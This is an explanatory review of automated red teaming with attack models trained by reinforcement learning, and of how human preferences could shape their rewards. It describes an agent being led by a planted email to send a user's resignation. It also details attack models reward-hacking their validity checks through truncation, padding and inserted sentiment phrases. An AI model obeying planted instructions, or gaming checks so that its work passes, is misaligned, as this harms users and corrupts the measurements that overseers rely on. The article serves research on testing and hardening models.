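# Human preferences in the reward of text-generating attack models: what has been tried and what goes wrong

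## What an attack model is and where human judgement can enter its reward

An attack model is a language model trained to write inputs that make another model, the target, fail (some papers call the target the victim or defender). Developers want to find the target's failures before anyone else does, count them and repair them. Using one model to search for another's failures in this way is called automated red teaming. Most attack models learn by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a text, the text gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. Nobody can write down a formula for what people would call a good attack, so the reward is nearly always a proxy reward, an automatic score that stands in for a person's judgement.

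The research has two main settings. In one, the target is a text classifier, a program that sorts sentences into categories such as positive and negative. The attack model takes a sentence that the classifier labels correctly and rewrites it so that the classifier labels it incorrectly. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from financial news. The classifier labelled as negative a sentence reporting that net sales had fallen from 59.9 to 49.8 million euros. A paraphrase kept both figures but described sales as "limited to" the lower one, and the classifier labelled it neutral, though an investor would read both sentences as the same bad news.

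In the other setting the target is a chatbot or an agent, and the attack model writes prompts that make it respond badly. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one language model to write opening questions for a chatbot and a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. Newer work often targets agents, which read email and web pages and act for a user. An agent can fail by obeying instructions a stranger has planted in what it reads, which is called prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a user wanted an out-of-office reply, but the browser agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

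A judge, which can be a classifier, a detector or another language model, decides whether an attack has worked. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test items, that a particular judge counts as successes, so it means very little unless the judge is named.

The main argument for training attack models is that they can produce more attacks than people can. Perez and colleagues wanted to complement manual testing because human annotation is expensive, which limits how many failures people can find. Even before any reinforcement learning, half a million machine-written questions drew 18,444 offensive replies. A large number of attacks also helps developers repair the target, because they use the attacks in its training. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack model that OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement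 learning on its production models. OpenAI then used the attacks to train GPT-5.6, its new model at the time. OpenAI's own summary, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the attack model succeeded in 84% of a set of test scenarios and human testers in 13%.

Some of that gap comes from the chance to practise. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the people when it wrote a single attack without testing it on the target, and did much better once it could try drafts. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. In the older chatbot experiment, 36% of the questions written by paid people were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the trained models' questions, so there too people and models were finding different failures. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and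 colleagues, 2026) likewise treats automated testing as a complement to human testing, with the advantage that an attack model can adapt to its target.

### One step of training

Suppose a classifier correctly labels the film review "The film is slow and never earns its ending" as negative, with 95% probability. The attack model writes four paraphrases. Three are still negative reviews, and the classifier gives them probabilities of 90%, 60% and 35% of being negative. The fourth praises the ending, so it is no longer a negative review and fails a validity check. If the reward is the fall in probability, with zero for anything invalid, the four paraphrases receive rewards of 0.05, 0.35, 0.60 and 0, which average 0.25. Training then adjusts the attack model to make the two paraphrases above the average more probable, word by word, and the two below it less probable, and the process repeats.

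*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) uses a loop of this kind against the safety filters of a financial-services system. Each round has four goals and twelve attacks per goal, and each attack's score is compared only with the scores of the others written for the same goal. If all twelve score the same, the group provides no training signal and the trainer drops it. Avoiding such ties is one reason to give partial credit. Padmakumar and colleagues use three levels: a low reward for output with no readable attack, a slightly higher one for a well-formed attack that fails, and a high reward for an attack that succeeds.

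When the target is an agent, the step has the same structure but more parts. In the GPT-Red loop, the trainer picks a task, a goal for the attack and the one place where the attack text may go. The attack model tries drafts on the target and submits a final version. An invalid attack gets a reward of zero. Otherwise, the target continues its task with the attack in place, and the outcome determines the reward. That outcome may depend on dozens of actions by the agent, which OpenAI gives as a reason for choosing reinforcement learning, since it can work with a score that arrives late and rarely.

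The attack model's reward is a number, with no reasons attached. What people care about affects what the model learns to write only if it is included in that number or in the checks around it. Reward hacking occurs when some text raises the number without doing what the number was meant to measure, and training will tend to produce such text if it exists.

One common brake is the KL penalty (for Kullback and Leibler, who devised the underlying measure), a cost for drifting away from the model that training started from. In its simplest form the attack model maximises

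R = r − β · [log π(x) − log ρ(x)]

where r is the reward for text x, π(x) is the probability that the attack model now gives to that text, ρ(x) is the probability that the starting model gives to it, and β sets the price of drifting. Averaged over the texts that the attack model writes, the bracket is the KL divergence between the two models. Suppose the paraphrase that earned 0.35 has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.3, and only 0.05 of the reward is left.

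Penalizing the attack model for drifting from its starting model keeps attacks readable, because the starting model writes fluent text. The penalty also slows diversity collapse, the narrowing of the output to a few patterns. Perez and colleagues tried several penalty strengths. With the weakest, the chatbot's replies were offensive more than 40% of the time, up from 3.7% before training, but 78% of the questions contained the same word. With the strongest, the questions were about as varied and as difficult as those from paid human adversaries. *Red-Bandit* (2025) omits the penalty for efficiency. Because the penalty measures only distance from the starting model, a paraphrase can be fluent and close to what that model would write even if it changes the original meaning.

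### Reward models and pairwise preferences

Rules and classifiers can supply r, and so can a reward model, which is trained on human labels or comparisons to predict how people would score a text. Chatbot developers have used reward models for years. *RLHFPoison* (2023), a study of what happens when some annotators rank dishonestly, describes the usual procedure, in which people rank a set of responses and the rankings are used to train a model that can score new ones.

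The simplest ranking is a pairwise preference, a label saying which of two texts a person thinks better. To turn such labels into scores, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each text has a hidden score R, and that the chance of a person preferring text A to text B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

In the film review example, paraphrase A reads "The film drags, and its ending feels unearned." Paraphrase B reads "film slow, ending it never earn." If the reward model currently scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice, so it is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. If the person chose B, training pulls the two scores together, and enough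 labels of that kind would reverse their order.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. A reward model trained this way therefore has no built-in threshold between acceptable and unacceptable attacks, and when both texts in a pair are invalid, one is still marked as preferred. The formula also puts everyone's preferences on a single scale. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, it implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. When people have different ideas of a good attack, the model can only treat their disagreement as noise.

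Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, apply the same formula to attacks. Their judge, a language model in the experiments, compares two attacks, each with the target's reply, and picks a winner. A separate check ensures that an attack that changes the meaning of the original request never beats one that keeps it. They chose comparisons because, in earlier work, language models had trouble giving accurate scores and did better at picking one of two.

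### What a person may have to judge

The question "Was this attack successful?" combines at least three questions: whether the target's response was bad, whether the attack was valid, and whether it was a good attack.

A bad response is easiest to recognise when the goal is plain, but the judge must still check the response against that goal. In a harmless hypothetical from Liu and colleagues, the goal is to obtain a chocolate-cake recipe, and the reply contains a person's email address and phone number but no recipe. The attack has failed, although the reply is bad. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) accounts for this by having a language model grade each reply from 0 to 10 for match with the goal, for harm and for detail. The reward is the match grade multiplied by the sum of the other two, divided by 200. A reply with grades of 10, 8 and 6 earns 0.7, and a reply with a match grade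 of zero earns nothing, whatever its other grades.

Validity concerns the attack text and the rules it must obey. For classifiers, the central rule is label invariance, which means that the altered text must keep the original's true label, so that the classifier's new answer is wrong. A program can detect that the classifier's label has flipped, but whether the flip is a mistake depends on what the new text means. Judging the response therefore depends almost entirely on judging validity. Chatbot work has a similar rule, and *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) adds a reward term for keeping the intent of the original request. For agents, the rules are mostly about access. GPT-Red may change a web page that a stranger could change, but not the search tool that fetches it. Programs can check much of this, and Wallace and colleagues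 combine such checks with checks by language models.

A good attack is natural, realistic and new, but the standards for these qualities are the loosest. Wallace and colleagues use a filter to judge realism, rejecting attacks on a chatbot's refusals that do not resemble a plausible user conversation. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, observed that earlier methods typically produced either varied attacks or effective ones, but rarely both. A lack of variety can have practical consequences. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reported that training on more prompt-injection attacks had left agents easier to hijack, and that a larger set of attacks may be one attack repeated. Newness also depends on the rest of the collection, so a person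 who rates attacks one at a time cannot know whether a text is a copy of many others.

### Where the judgement can enter

The most cautious approach is to have people check only finished attacks. Their judgements then correct the reported success rate without changing the attack model. Roth and colleagues did this on a small scale to see whether their paraphrases had kept the true label. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) used human checks for an attack model aimed at reward models, because a text that fools a reward model may also fool a language-model judge, which would then miss a real success.

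People can also supply labels before training starts, and a classifier trained on those labels then serves as the reward. Perez and colleagues trained their classifier on labelled conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots, and the attack model's reward rose with the probability that the classifier gave to "offensive". People had rated only the responses, not the validity or realism of the attacks. The classifier also makes mistakes. Perez and colleagues warn of false positives, which are texts that the classifier counts as successes but a careful person would not. Where these are common, they advise using the classifier only to nominate candidates for people or other classifiers to check.

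People could compare pairs of attacks, and their preferences could be used to train a reward model. This would let them express the judgements that are hardest to put into rules, such as which of two paraphrases sounds like something a person would write. Paulus and colleagues use a variant called direct preference optimisation, which trains the attack model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. So does *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), which ranks attacks on agents by an automatic score of how far each one got and drops pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.1 as too close to rank. Neither uses human preferences, and text attack models that do are hard to find.

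The last option is for people to score attacks during training. *Red-Bandit* lists human judgement as a possible source of reward, alongside rules and learned classifiers, but uses a rule. The number of attacks to be scored explains the choice. The loop of Liu and colleagues produces 48 attacks a round for 50 rounds, so a person would have to read 2,400 exchanges for one fairly small run, and training would have to wait for each batch to be scored. Padmakumar and colleagues have 36,220 prompts in their training set, and each needs at least one attack. Direct scoring would remove the need for a learned imitation of human judgement, but a person would have to score every attempt, including all the early and hopeless ones.

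Roth and colleagues called the components and constraints of their reward "simply proxies for human preferences" and named "incorporating actual human preferences into the reward objective" as future work.

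## Training experiments with automatic rules as the reward

Roth and colleagues built a reward from the classifier's confidence and five automatic checks. They described it as a proxy for human preferences, though it contained no human ratings of attacks. They trained an attack model on it, adjusted the checks when they disliked the output, and at the end asked people whether a sample of the successful attacks had kept their true label. Few experiments include all these stages, so this one gives a fairly good idea of how far rules can replace human judgement.

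Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues first published this work in a short 2022 abstract, *A Multi-Faceted Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*. They reported that their reward avoided many cases of reward hacking and that the resulting attacks were "human-preferred". The longer 2024 paper supports the claim about reward hacking better than the claim about human preference.

### How the reward worked

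The attack model began as a version of T5, Google's text-to-text language model, that was already trained to paraphrase. Its targets were two sentiment classifiers, one that sorted extracts from film reviews into positive and negative, and one that sorted fragments of financial news into positive, neutral and negative. Roth and colleagues left out long sentences, as well as training sentences that the classifier already got wrong, which left 2,972 film sentences and 1,370 financial ones for training.

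Each paraphrase received the reward

r = max(0, min(10, 35 × v × d))

Here d is the fall in the classifier's confidence in the correct label, and v is 1 if the paraphrase passes every check and 0 otherwise. A valid paraphrase that lowers the confidence by 0.2 gets a reward of 35 × 0.2 = 7. One that lowers it by 0.4 would get 14, but the reward is capped at 10. The reward is 0 if the paraphrase fails any check or raises the classifier's confidence in the correct label.

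The reward reaches its cap when the probability of the correct label drops by about 0.29, and the formula does not depend on whether the label flips. In the earlier example, the classifier called a film review negative with 95% probability. A valid paraphrase that lowers this to 60% earns 10, the same as one that lowers it to 35%, even though the classifier still gives the right answer at 60%.

The training algorithm, REINFORCE, compares each reward with the average for 48 paraphrases that the attack model recently wrote for the same sentence. Training also subtracts a KL penalty, with β at 0.4, from the reward. The film-review runs could last 100 passes through the training sentences. That is about 297,000 scored paraphrases, not counting those needed for the averages, and too many to pay people to read.

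The checks therefore had to do the reading:

| Check | What a paraphrase needs in order to pass |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | A language-inference model, which judges whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, gives less than a 0.2 probability that the paraphrase contradicts the original |
| Similarity | The two sentences' embeddings (lists of numbers meant to capture their meaning) have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 |
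| Acceptability | A grammar classifier gives at least a 0.5 probability that the sentence is acceptable English |
| Length | The paraphrase is within 30 characters of the original's length |
| Contrast phrases | The paraphrase does not start or end with a linking phrase such as "however", unless the original does |

The contradiction check is the main way of enforcing label invariance, the most important requirement. It does this imperfectly, because a paraphrase can change the sentiment of a sentence without contradicting it. For example, "Beautifully shot" does not contradict "Beautifully shot, but far too slow", but it leaves out the complaint and is only 18 characters shorter.

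The checks are also pass-or-fail. A paraphrase with a similarity of 0.81 gets the same reward as one with 0.99, so the reward does not train the attack model to stay closer to the original than the threshold requires. Three of the five checks are small neural networks that make mistakes. Roth and colleagues chose small ones for speed and to fit in a single graphics card's memory, and noted that larger ones would do better.

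### The success rates

After training, the attack model wrote 48 paraphrases of each test sentence. Roth and colleagues counted an attack as successful if at least one paraphrase passed all five checks and changed the classifier's label. With beam search, which keeps the most probable candidates at each step of generating text, the success rate rose after training from 14.5% to 85.5% on film reviews and from 11.3% to 88.1% on financial news. These figures come from the paper's results table. The accompanying text gives the best results as 61.9% and 82.0%, but a later comparison with other attacks uses 85.5% and 88.1%, so the lower figures may be left over from an earlier draft.

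How much training appeared to help depended heavily on how the model generated its text. When it sampled words at random according to their probabilities, the best result on film reviews was 46.8%, up from 30.6%. Roth and colleagues also saw large differences between the three models they trained for each setting from different random starting points, and they reported whichever did best on separate validation data.

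They also ran older attack programs, which change a sentence a word or so at a time, under the same five checks. One of these succeeded on 67.7% of film reviews with about 52 queries to the classifier per sentence, while the trained model succeeded on 85.5% with 48. The most successful of the older programs reached 93.9% but needed 976 queries on average. In another experiment, on a classifier that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, training raised the success rate from 42.2% to 95.8%.

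In all of these experiments, the checks that set the reward also decide what counts as a success. If the attack model learns to write text that wrongly passes the contradiction check, that text earns a reward and counts as a success. The success rate can therefore rise because the model has become better at fooling the classifier or better at fooling the checks, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

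### What the attack model learned to write

Roth and colleagues list 17 kinds of rewriting that they saw during training. One is genuine paraphrase, and others are expected, such as swapping synonyms and moving phrases around. No person would call many of the rest paraphrases. Some of these failed the checks and earned no reward, while others passed. Roth and colleagues describe ignored grammar as reward hacking. They do not trace every behaviour to a particular check, but the likely weak point is easy to see for most of them.

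Truncated sentences can pass the contradiction check because they assert less than the original and contradict none of it. In the extreme case, the output is very short, sometimes little more than the film's title. The attack model also padded sentences by repeating a word until it reached the maximum length, or by repeating a phrase from the end of the sentence. Padding keeps all the original words, so a similarity score may barely change, and only the acceptability check is likely to reject the result.

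Outright contradictions are more surprising, because a contradiction detector was supposed to catch them. In the paper's example, the attack model removed the word that made a review negative and left nearly everything else in place. That keeps the similarity high, so only the contradiction detector can catch the change. If it misses, the attack model gets the full reward for a text whose new label is correct. When the attack model dropped grammar and produced a string of keywords from the review, the weak point was the acceptability classifier, because the string passed if the classifier rated it even slightly more likely to be acceptable than not.

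Roth and colleagues changed the reward repeatedly at this stage, adding two of the five checks. They introduced the length rule in response to the very short sentences. They banned contrast phrases after the attack model had learned to soften a sentence by putting "however" or "nonetheless" at one end, regardless of the sentence's true sentiment.

The length rule protects validity, because a review cut down to the title has lost its meaning. The ban on adding "nonetheless" instead reflects a human preference about what makes a good attack. A negative review with "nonetheless" added is usually still negative, so a classifier that calls it positive has made a real mistake. Roth and colleagues put the ban in the reward because they read the output, disliked the trick and wanted "more interesting solutions".

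After the ban, the trained model softened text in much the same way with new wording. The paper prints eight of the model's beam-search candidates for one unfavourable review, and all eight end in "but there is something" or a clipped version of it. For a news item about ten job cuts, the model wrote that the company would "find success" in making them. Roth and colleagues point out that the model had learned which phrases shift sentiment and was inserting them into many different sentences. They would have preferred paraphrases tailored to each sentence. The job-cuts example has a more serious problem, because an investor could reasonably read the new sentence as better news than the old one. In that case, the classifier's new answer would not be a mistake.

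### What the human check found

Roth and colleagues checked how often this happened in 41 sentences from the financial test set. A sentence could have dozens of successful attacks, so they used a clustering program to pick a varied subset, usually 6 to 12. Three annotators judged whether each paraphrase had the same sentiment as the original from an investor's point of view, and the majority decided. All three were co-authors of the paper, but they did not know which method had produced which text.

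The trained model's attacks kept the original label in 59% of cases, compared with 50% for the most successful of the older attack programs and 100% for the paraphraser before training.

Roth and colleagues describe 59% and 50% as roughly similar in one place and as a win for their model in another. The first description is safer because, if each of the 41 sentences counts as one independent observation, the margin of error on 59% is about 15 percentage points either way. The untrained paraphraser's 100% is hard to compare with either figure because it had successful attacks for only 18 of the 41 sentences. Those were probably the easy ones, where an ordinary rewording was enough to confuse the classifier. A fair comparison would need the trained model's figure for the same 18 sentences.

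Multiplying 88.1% by 59% does not give a true success rate of 52%, for several reasons. The simplest is that the two numbers describe different models. The 88.1% comes from a run with ordinary beam search, while the annotators read texts from a run with a more varied form of beam search, which succeeded on about 80% of sentences.

The two numbers also aren't directly comparable, because the success rate counts original sentences with at least one success in 48 attempts, while the annotators judged individual paraphrases. Suppose a sentence has six successful paraphrases, each with an independent 59% chance of keeping its label. The chance that at least one keeps it is 1 − 0.41⁶, or 99.5%, so nearly every successfully attacked sentence would still have a valid attack and the rate would stay near 80%. If instead a sentence's paraphrases either all keep the label or all lose it, which is plausible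 for a model that reuses the same phrases, only 59% of the successfully attacked sentences would have a valid attack, and the rate would drop to about 47%.

The annotators did not see a typical sample, so even that range may be wrong. Roth and colleagues picked sentences on which both the trained model and the rival program had succeeded, and aimed for a rough balance of positive, neutral and negative ones. The clustering program selected for variety, so rare kinds of paraphrase could be overrepresented. Nobody checked the film reviews.

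The authors ask readers to weigh the lost labels against a success rate about eight times that of the untrained paraphraser. For the run that the annotators judged, the ratio was about six. That is still a large gain, and the untrained model produced so few attacks that its perfect record of keeping labels is of limited use. But the annotators said only whether the sentiment had stayed the same and did not choose between attacks, so "human-preferred" overstates what they did.

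### Other ways to combine the rules

*DANCin SEQ2SEQ* (Wong, 2017), the earliest experiment of this kind, went much worse. It trained a neural network to rewrite spam so that a spam filter would accept it. The reward was a weighted sum of the filter's probability that the message was not spam and the similarity between the old and new messages, as scored by a separate network. The weight on the filter's probability ranged from 0.5 to 0.95.

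When the reward is a sum of two scores, a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. Suppose similarity and the filter's probability that the text is legitimate each have a weight of one half. A faithful rewrite with a similarity of 0.9 and a 5% probability of being legitimate gets a reward of 0.475, while a string of nonsense with a similarity of 0.1 and a 99% probability gets 0.545. Training will therefore favour the nonsense. Under the pass-or-fail checks of Roth and colleagues, the nonsense would get no reward.

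Wong saw much the same thing. As training went on, the network produced strings of words typical of ordinary office email at Enron, whose messages made up the dataset, and the reward for fooling the filter outweighed the penalty for lost meaning. Other outputs drifted from the original message, especially when the weight on fooling was high. In every run, the output collapsed into repeated, almost meaningless words within one to four passes through the data. The more faithful rewrites lowered the filter's confidence, but mostly not enough to change its classification.

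The weighted sum was probably not the only cause. Wong's network started out able only to reproduce emails and had no KL penalty, whereas Roth and colleagues started with a competent paraphraser and penalised drift. Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, provide some evidence that the starting point matters. Their reward was also a weighted sum, with weights of 1 for lowering the classifier's confidence in the true label, 0.5 for similar meaning and 0.25 for similar spelling. In principle it has the same flaw as Wong's, because a text that fools the classifier completely but keeps nothing of the original earns up to 1, while a perfectly faithful text that leaves the classifier 90% confident in the true label earns 0.85.

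To test the weights, Vijayaraghavan and Roy set one close to 1 and the others close to 0. When almost only fooling the classifier counted, the text drifted from the original, but slowly and not completely. They attributed the limited drift to earlier training on paraphrases and misspellings, which used five million pairs of texts. They only read a few examples, so their evidence cannot show how much each weight matters. With the standard weights, the attack reduced a film-review classifier's accuracy from 90% to 18.5%, and in their own human check 94.6% of annotations matched the original label.

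*ReinforceBug* (Sabir, Babar and Gaire, 2021) combined the two designs. Its attack model chooses which words to alter across a whole collection of texts, and how to alter them, rather than writing sentences. An altered text must stay under limits for spelling and grammar errors and have a similarity to the original of at least 0.6. The reward also includes these three measures, so doing better than the minimum raises it. This addresses one weakness of pass-or-fail checks, but the scores are still all automatic.

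Sabir and colleagues also barred changes to names and web addresses, reasoning that a spam message with a broken link no longer serves its purpose. Such rules can have a very large effect on the success rate. On a collection of tweets, ReinforceBug succeeded 15% of the time and an older program called TextBugger 66%. But TextBugger had altered nearly 98% of the web addresses, and about a quarter of the words in its texts were misspelled. Which attack is better depends on whether a person would accept TextBugger's texts, which the success rates don't measure.

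*Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (Kassem and Saad, 2024) reports the experiment most like the one by Roth and colleagues. Kassem and Saad also trained a paraphraser from the T5 family, but they replaced embedding similarity with a test of whether the original and the paraphrase imply each other. Their score is the average of the probabilities of implication in each direction. They moved away from embeddings because a common similarity score rated "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop" as close in meaning.

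This is closer to what people mean by a paraphrase than the absence of contradiction is. "Beautifully shot, but far too slow" implies "Beautifully shot", but not the reverse, so the truncated review would score around 0.5 where a full paraphrase would score close to 1. An attack with missing content can still earn a high reward, because Kassem and Saad give this score only half the weight and the classifier's error the other half, so a large enough error can make up for the lower score. They discard finished attacks only if the score is below 0.5, which is about what the truncated review would get. Three annotators found that 72% of 36 film-review attacks had kept their label. This is higher than 59%, but the texts, annotators and instructions were all different, so the better rule may not be the reason.

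Newer work has not always added rules. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They considered a reward that mixes the drop in the classifier's confidence with a similarity score, but saw no clear benefit from tuning the mixture and set the weight of similarity to zero. To preserve meaning, they instead limited the number of words or word fragments the attack may change, normally to three. The attack reduced the classifiers' accuracy to about 2% or less. The paper lists the lack of a grammar rule among its limitations.

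A small edit does not reliably preserve the correct label in this task. For example, "A man is playing an instrument" follows from "A man is playing a guitar", but if the edit changes "an instrument" to "a piano", it no longer follows. A classifier that changes its answer accordingly is right, but the accuracy measure of Chen and colleagues would count it as fooled because it compares the answer with the old label. They report no human check of the labels, so we can't tell how much of the fall in accuracy comes from such cases.

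### What patching the rules can achieve

Adding a rule does solve the problem it targets. With the length check in place, a review cut down to a film's title could no longer earn a reward or count as a success. Roth and colleagues looked for unwanted behaviour only in the training data, so they did not tailor the rules to the test sentences.

Somebody has to notice a behaviour before writing a rule against it. A reader who skims a few hundred outputs will easily spot a repeated word or a missing verb, but may well miss a financial sentence that has become slightly more cheerful. Rules written from skimming will therefore tend to remove the ridiculous attacks and leave the plausible ones whose label has changed, which do the most damage to a measurement. A narrow rule also lets the model switch to a close substitute, as with the contrast phrases, while a broad one rejects good paraphrases,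 some of which are more than 30 characters shorter than the original.

Roth and colleagues accept that their constraints let some bad examples through, but argue that the components are only proxies in any case and that the reward can still be effective as long as such behaviours "remain limited". This is a good answer if people are going to read the attacks anyway, because the reward then only has to produce a decent share of real ones, and 59% would be enough.

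A reward that lets through a fair number of attacks that change the correct label may still produce training data good enough to improve a classifier, at least with a filter behind it. Kassem and Saad removed attacks with low implication scores and added the rest to the training data of five classifiers. Accuracy on ordinary test sentences rose in most cases, though usually by about a percentage point or less. On film reviews, one classifier rose from 91.4% to 92.6%, while another fell from 94.3% to 94.0%. Accuracy on the attacks rose by about eight points on average.

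The reply is much weaker when the aim is to measure how often a classifier fails, because every changed label is then wrongly counted as a failure. "Limited" would have to mean a small percentage, and the rules can't be used to measure that percentage because the texts in question have already passed them. In the one sample that Roth and colleagues had people read, 41% of the trained model's successes had changed their label, even though all five rules were in force.

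## Rating studies: what people say of machine-written attacks, how often they agree and what it costs

Roth and colleagues had three co-authors judge 41 sentences to find out how many attacks had kept their true label. Other researchers have asked hundreds of people outside their teams similar questions, mostly about attacks on sentiment classifiers, since almost anyone can say whether a review is favourable. These people rated only finished attacks, but their answers are still the best available guide to how far automatic success rates differ from human judgement, and to how noisy and expensive the labels would be if a developer used them in the reward.

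### Whether altered texts keep their meaning

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, studied TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two programs that swap words for near-synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. For each combination of program and dataset, they took 100 successful attacks and had ten crowd workers compare each one with its original. The workers rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, both well below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues proposed as the minimum. In one film review, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier switched from positive to negative, which was reasonable because the new words made the review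 negative.

TextFooler already had automatic similarity checks, so Morris and colleagues used human ratings to find better thresholds for them. Workers rated pairs of words, and then whole passages produced at five different thresholds. They settled on a minimum similarity of 0.9 for swapped words and 0.98 for passages, where the average answer about passages was roughly "agree". With these thresholds and an added grammar checker, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on long film reviews, from 86.6% to 10.6% on short ones and from 93.2% to 5.3% on business reviews. On two sets of language-inference questions, it fell from about 95% to 7.2% and 14.8%.

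This doesn't mean that people would have rejected six out of seven of the original attacks, because a threshold strict enough to lift the average rating also throws out good texts, and a program that can only swap words has little room to look for replacements. Most of the fall came from the word threshold. With only that check removed, the success rate rose back to between 53% and 87%, depending on the dataset. The workers whose judgments set that threshold saw pairs of words without a sentence, and words that are not synonyms in general may be interchangeable in a particular review.

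Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested nine programs of this kind with 378 participants and more than 3,000 short texts. Participants gave altered reviews their original label 71.9% of the time. They also agreed with the dataset on only 88.8% of unaltered reviews, so the attacks can't be responsible for every mismatch. If people make mistakes equally often with both kinds of text, and s is the share of altered reviews whose sentiment really changed, then

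0.888 × (1 − s) + 0.112 × s = 0.719

which gives s ≈ 0.22. The true share may be lower, because participants found the altered texts less clear (2.60 on a four-point scale, against 3.44) and probably made more mistakes with them. Participants also thought that a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered reviews, compared with 21.4% of the others. They saw new grammatical errors in 40.6% of the attacks, whereas an automatic grammar checker found errors in 17.7%.

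People who write attacks do not necessarily preserve meaning better than attack programs do. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, had 43 crowd workers change single words in film reviews and see the classifier's response after every change. The workers flipped the classifier's answer on 48.8% of 170 reviews. A separate group then rated the sentiment, and only 58% of the successful human-written attacks had kept it, compared with 82% to 93% for four attack programs. The instructions told the workers to preserve the meaning, but all their feedback came from the classifier. An attack model with a weak validity check is in a similar position, and the workers, like such a model, seem to have drifted towards changes that fooled the classifier but altered the meaning.

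Both studies covered the same four programs, or close variants of them, but people's judgements of the output were quite different:

| Attack program | Kept its label, according to Mozes and colleagues | Kept its label, according to Dyrmishi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 93% | 86% |
| Faster version of GeneticAttack | 86% | 84% |
| SememePSO | 82% | 64% |
| BAE | 82% | 55% |

Length is probably one reason. Mozes and colleagues used film reviews that average over 200 words, while Dyrmishi and colleagues set a limit of 50, and a long review usually repeats its opinion often enough that changing a few words doesn't hide it. In *LBA* (2026), ten volunteers labelled the output of five attack methods. On short film reviews, 63% to 70% of their answers matched the original label. On long ones, 87% to 91% matched for four of the methods and 64% for the fifth. Length may also explain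 some of the high figures in attack papers' own checks. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021), for example, reported 94% with three raters per text, also on long film reviews.

The studies also sampled texts and counted answers differently. Dyrmishi and colleagues chose equal numbers of heavily and lightly altered texts and counted every participant's answer separately. Mozes and colleagues averaged three or more ratings per text and left out texts whose average was exactly neutral, which removes many of the doubtful cases.

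The evidence is mixed on whether limiting how many words an attack changes preserves the text's label. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that the share of changed words affected how suspicious a text looked but not whether it kept its label. In *LBA*, the method that changed the most words had the lowest score on both short and long reviews, but five methods are too few to settle the matter. Neither result supports relying on an edit limit alone, as Chen and colleagues did with their three-word rule.

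Another approach is to add a sentence to the original text without changing the rest. In *T3*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2019) did this with customer reviews and with passages for a question-answering system. They recruited 533 crowd workers, of whom 505 answered questions about original and attacked texts. The workers' accuracy on sentiment fell from 95% to 82%, and their score on questions about the passages fell from 91 to 82 or 83 out of 100, depending on the version of the attack. Wang and colleagues describe people as "barely affected", which understates the 13-point fall in accuracy on sentiment.

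Some of the drop in the score on questions came from how the T3 team combined answers. When different answers tied for the most votes, the team chose one at random. Breaking every tie in favour of the answer closest to the correct one would have raised the score from 83 to 89. That rule requires knowing the correct answer, so 89 is too favourable, and it might also have raised the score on the original passages.

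By 2026 a language model could rewrite whole passages more faithfully than paid people did. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) had people and the model Llama 3.3 rewrite true and invented personal stories to fool an automatic lie detector. Then 349 raters judged whether each rewrite followed realistically from a three-sentence summary of the original. They could not reliably tell from reading whether a story was true, because people are barely better than chance at spotting lies. The model's rewrites were rated as highly as the original stories. The human rewrites were rated lower, and Pfründer and colleagues discarded the 70 lowest-rated of 293. A three-sentence summary leaves out most of a story, though, so a rewrite could change many details and still get a good rating.

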